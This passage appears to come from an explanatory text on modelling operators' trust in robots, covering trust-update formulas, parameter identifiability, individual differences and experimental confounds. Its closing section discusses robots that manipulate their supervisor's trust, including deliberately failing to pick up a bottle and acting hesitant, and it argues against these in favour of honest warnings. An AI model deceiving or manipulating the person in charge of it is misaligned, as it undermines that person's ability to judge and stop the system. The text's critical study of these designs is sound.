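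apparent performance = 100 − n × (1 − s) × errors

new trust = old trust + 0.5 × (apparent performance − old trust)

Here *n* is the share of errors she notices, as in the earlier formula for perceived reliability. The new term, *s*, is the share of noticed errors that she blames on the surroundings.

| Operator | After the clear stretch | After smoke | After more smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices every error and blames the robot | 85.0 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
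| Notices half of the errors and blames the robot | 87.5 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Notices every error and blames half of those in smoke on the smoke | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

Lee and Moray's equation would predict the same trust for all three operators, because the robot's performance was the same. In this example, however, the first operator's trust ends up more than 11 points below that of each of the other two. If each operator would get 80 moves right by hand in the smoke, the first will now take over, while the other two will leave the driving to a robot that gets only 70 right.

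The operator who blames the smoke has a reasonable estimate of the robot for clear air, where it gets 90 moves right, but she wrongly applies that estimate to smoke. If she kept a separate estimate for smoke, also starting at 80, it would fall to 75 and then 72.5. She would take over in the smoke and hand back control when the air cleared. The operator who misses half of the errors can't do this, because in her experience the robot works almost as well in smoke, so she needs a better display.

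### Fitting the extra terms

The last two operators have almost the same trust for completely different reasons, which makes *n* and *s* hard to estimate. Researchers call a parameter *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different data. In the example, *n* and *s* are not identifiable from trust ratings alone, however many are collected, because trust depends on them only through n × (1 − s). An operator who notices half of the errors and blames the robot for all of those would have the same trust as one who notices every error and blames the robot for half. Asking how many errors the robot made would distinguish them, because after a smoky stretch the first would say 15 and the second would say 30.

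| Term | Data that would fit it |
|---|---|
| Share of errors noticed | Questions about known errors, during a pause |
| Share blamed on the surroundings | Questions about causes, and trust ratings for each kind of place |
| Effect of the surroundings on the robot | A log of errors in smoke, darkness and clear air |
| Effect of distance | The same people beside the robot and far away, with the same view |
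| Effect of workload | A second task that switches on and off while the robot's reliability stays the same |

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass write in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* that existing models leave out many of these factors because of the amount of data needed to include them. They recommend modelling trust, workload and situation awareness together, and including risk because it can lower reliance even when trust stays the same.

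Differences between people also make it harder to estimate how each factor affects trust. Among Xu's participants, trust ratings depended strongly on who gave them and were only weakly linked to the robot's failures. Suppose ten people use a good camera and ten others use a bad one, and trust varies between people by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated effect of the camera would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, too large to detect most realistic effects. If all 20 people used both cameras, and the change in their trust varied by 0.8 points, the margin would shrink to about 0.4. Half of them should start with each camera, because trust carries over from one run to the next.

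People also react differently to the same events. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) reports a study of 51 people supervising a robot. The researchers classed 59.2% of the fitted individual models as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. If optimists react less to failures than to successes, an optimist with a perfect display would look much like an ordinary operator who misses errors. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change each person's display and see whether their reaction to errors changed too.

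When a model treats trust as a hidden variable, different levels of trust can predict the same behaviour. In OPTIMo's formula for interventions, adding 0.1 to trust throughout and raising the constant from 131.2 to 146.9 would predict exactly the same interventions. The same behaviour could therefore describe a person with more trust who likes to be in control or a person with less trust who doesn't mind handing control over. Trust ratings can help to fix the level, but people also use rating scales differently.

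If two factors always change together, their effects can't be separated, even with a good mix of people and repeated measurements. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, each view came with its own structure to build, so either could have affected the results. In a burning building, smoke may block the operator's view, interfere with the robot's sensors and frighten the operator at the same time. An experimenter would need runs in which smoke blocks only the camera, runs in which only the robot's navigation gets worse, and runs with both problems or neither. For a new operator with little data, software could start with typical values for people in general and adjust them as it collected data on that operator.

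### Should a robot steer its user's trust?

A robot that can predict its supervisor's trust can also try to change it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* describes a plan for the robot to guide that trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium". The obvious objection is that the robot would be manipulating the person who is supposed to be in charge of it.

Chen and colleagues' model has only one number for trust, and this limitation is clearest when the robot fails on purpose to pick up a bottle. They describe this as calibrating trust, and it would make the person more cautious about the glass. But she would also learn that the robot is bad at picking up bottles, when it is actually good at it. A single number can't show that her judgment of the robot is now accurate for the glass but wrong for the bottles. They acknowledge that a separate level of trust for each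 function might be more accurate.

Their model also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. That would no longer be true if users found out that the robot sometimes fails on purpose. They might then dismiss a real failure as staged and let the robot continue when they should stop it.

The case for deliberate failure depends on the robot having no other way to warn the person, not even a light or a recorded message. The usual defence is that dropping a bottle is worth it if this prevents a broken glass. In the simulation, a robot that failed deliberately scored −1.36 points on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. But the robot could do better by honestly asking the person to take the glass. If she agreed, the team would score at least 0, because taking over never loses points and the robot fails with the other objects only on purpose. If she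 also let it move everything else, they would score 2.9.

Starting with the bottles is much easier to defend. It also changes the person's trust, but by showing her something true about the robot, and it would still work if she knew why the robot had chosen that order. Every robot affects its user's trust somehow, so a designer can't avoid the problem by ignoring trust. Even this strategy could cause harm if success with bottles led her to trust the robot with glass when it handles glass badly.

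Xu's robots are a less clear case. When their estimate of a person's trust drops sharply, they slow down and steer more smoothly, partly to seem hesitant and prompt the person to help. Slowing down is useful because it gives her more time to react. But she could easily think the robot has become less certain of its route, when it is responding to its estimate of her trust and may be no less certain than before.

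Steering a person's trust can also fail because people differ. Hussein and colleagues describe Andrew Clare's model of one person managing several unmanned vehicles, which predicted that lower initial trust would improve performance by making people intervene more. When Clare tested this with real people, lowering their trust made no difference to overall performance, and it led to more errors, possibly because the extra interventions overloaded them. Only frequent video-game players performed better with lowered trust. A robot that used this model to lower everyone's trust would have helped the gamers but might have overloaded many of the others.
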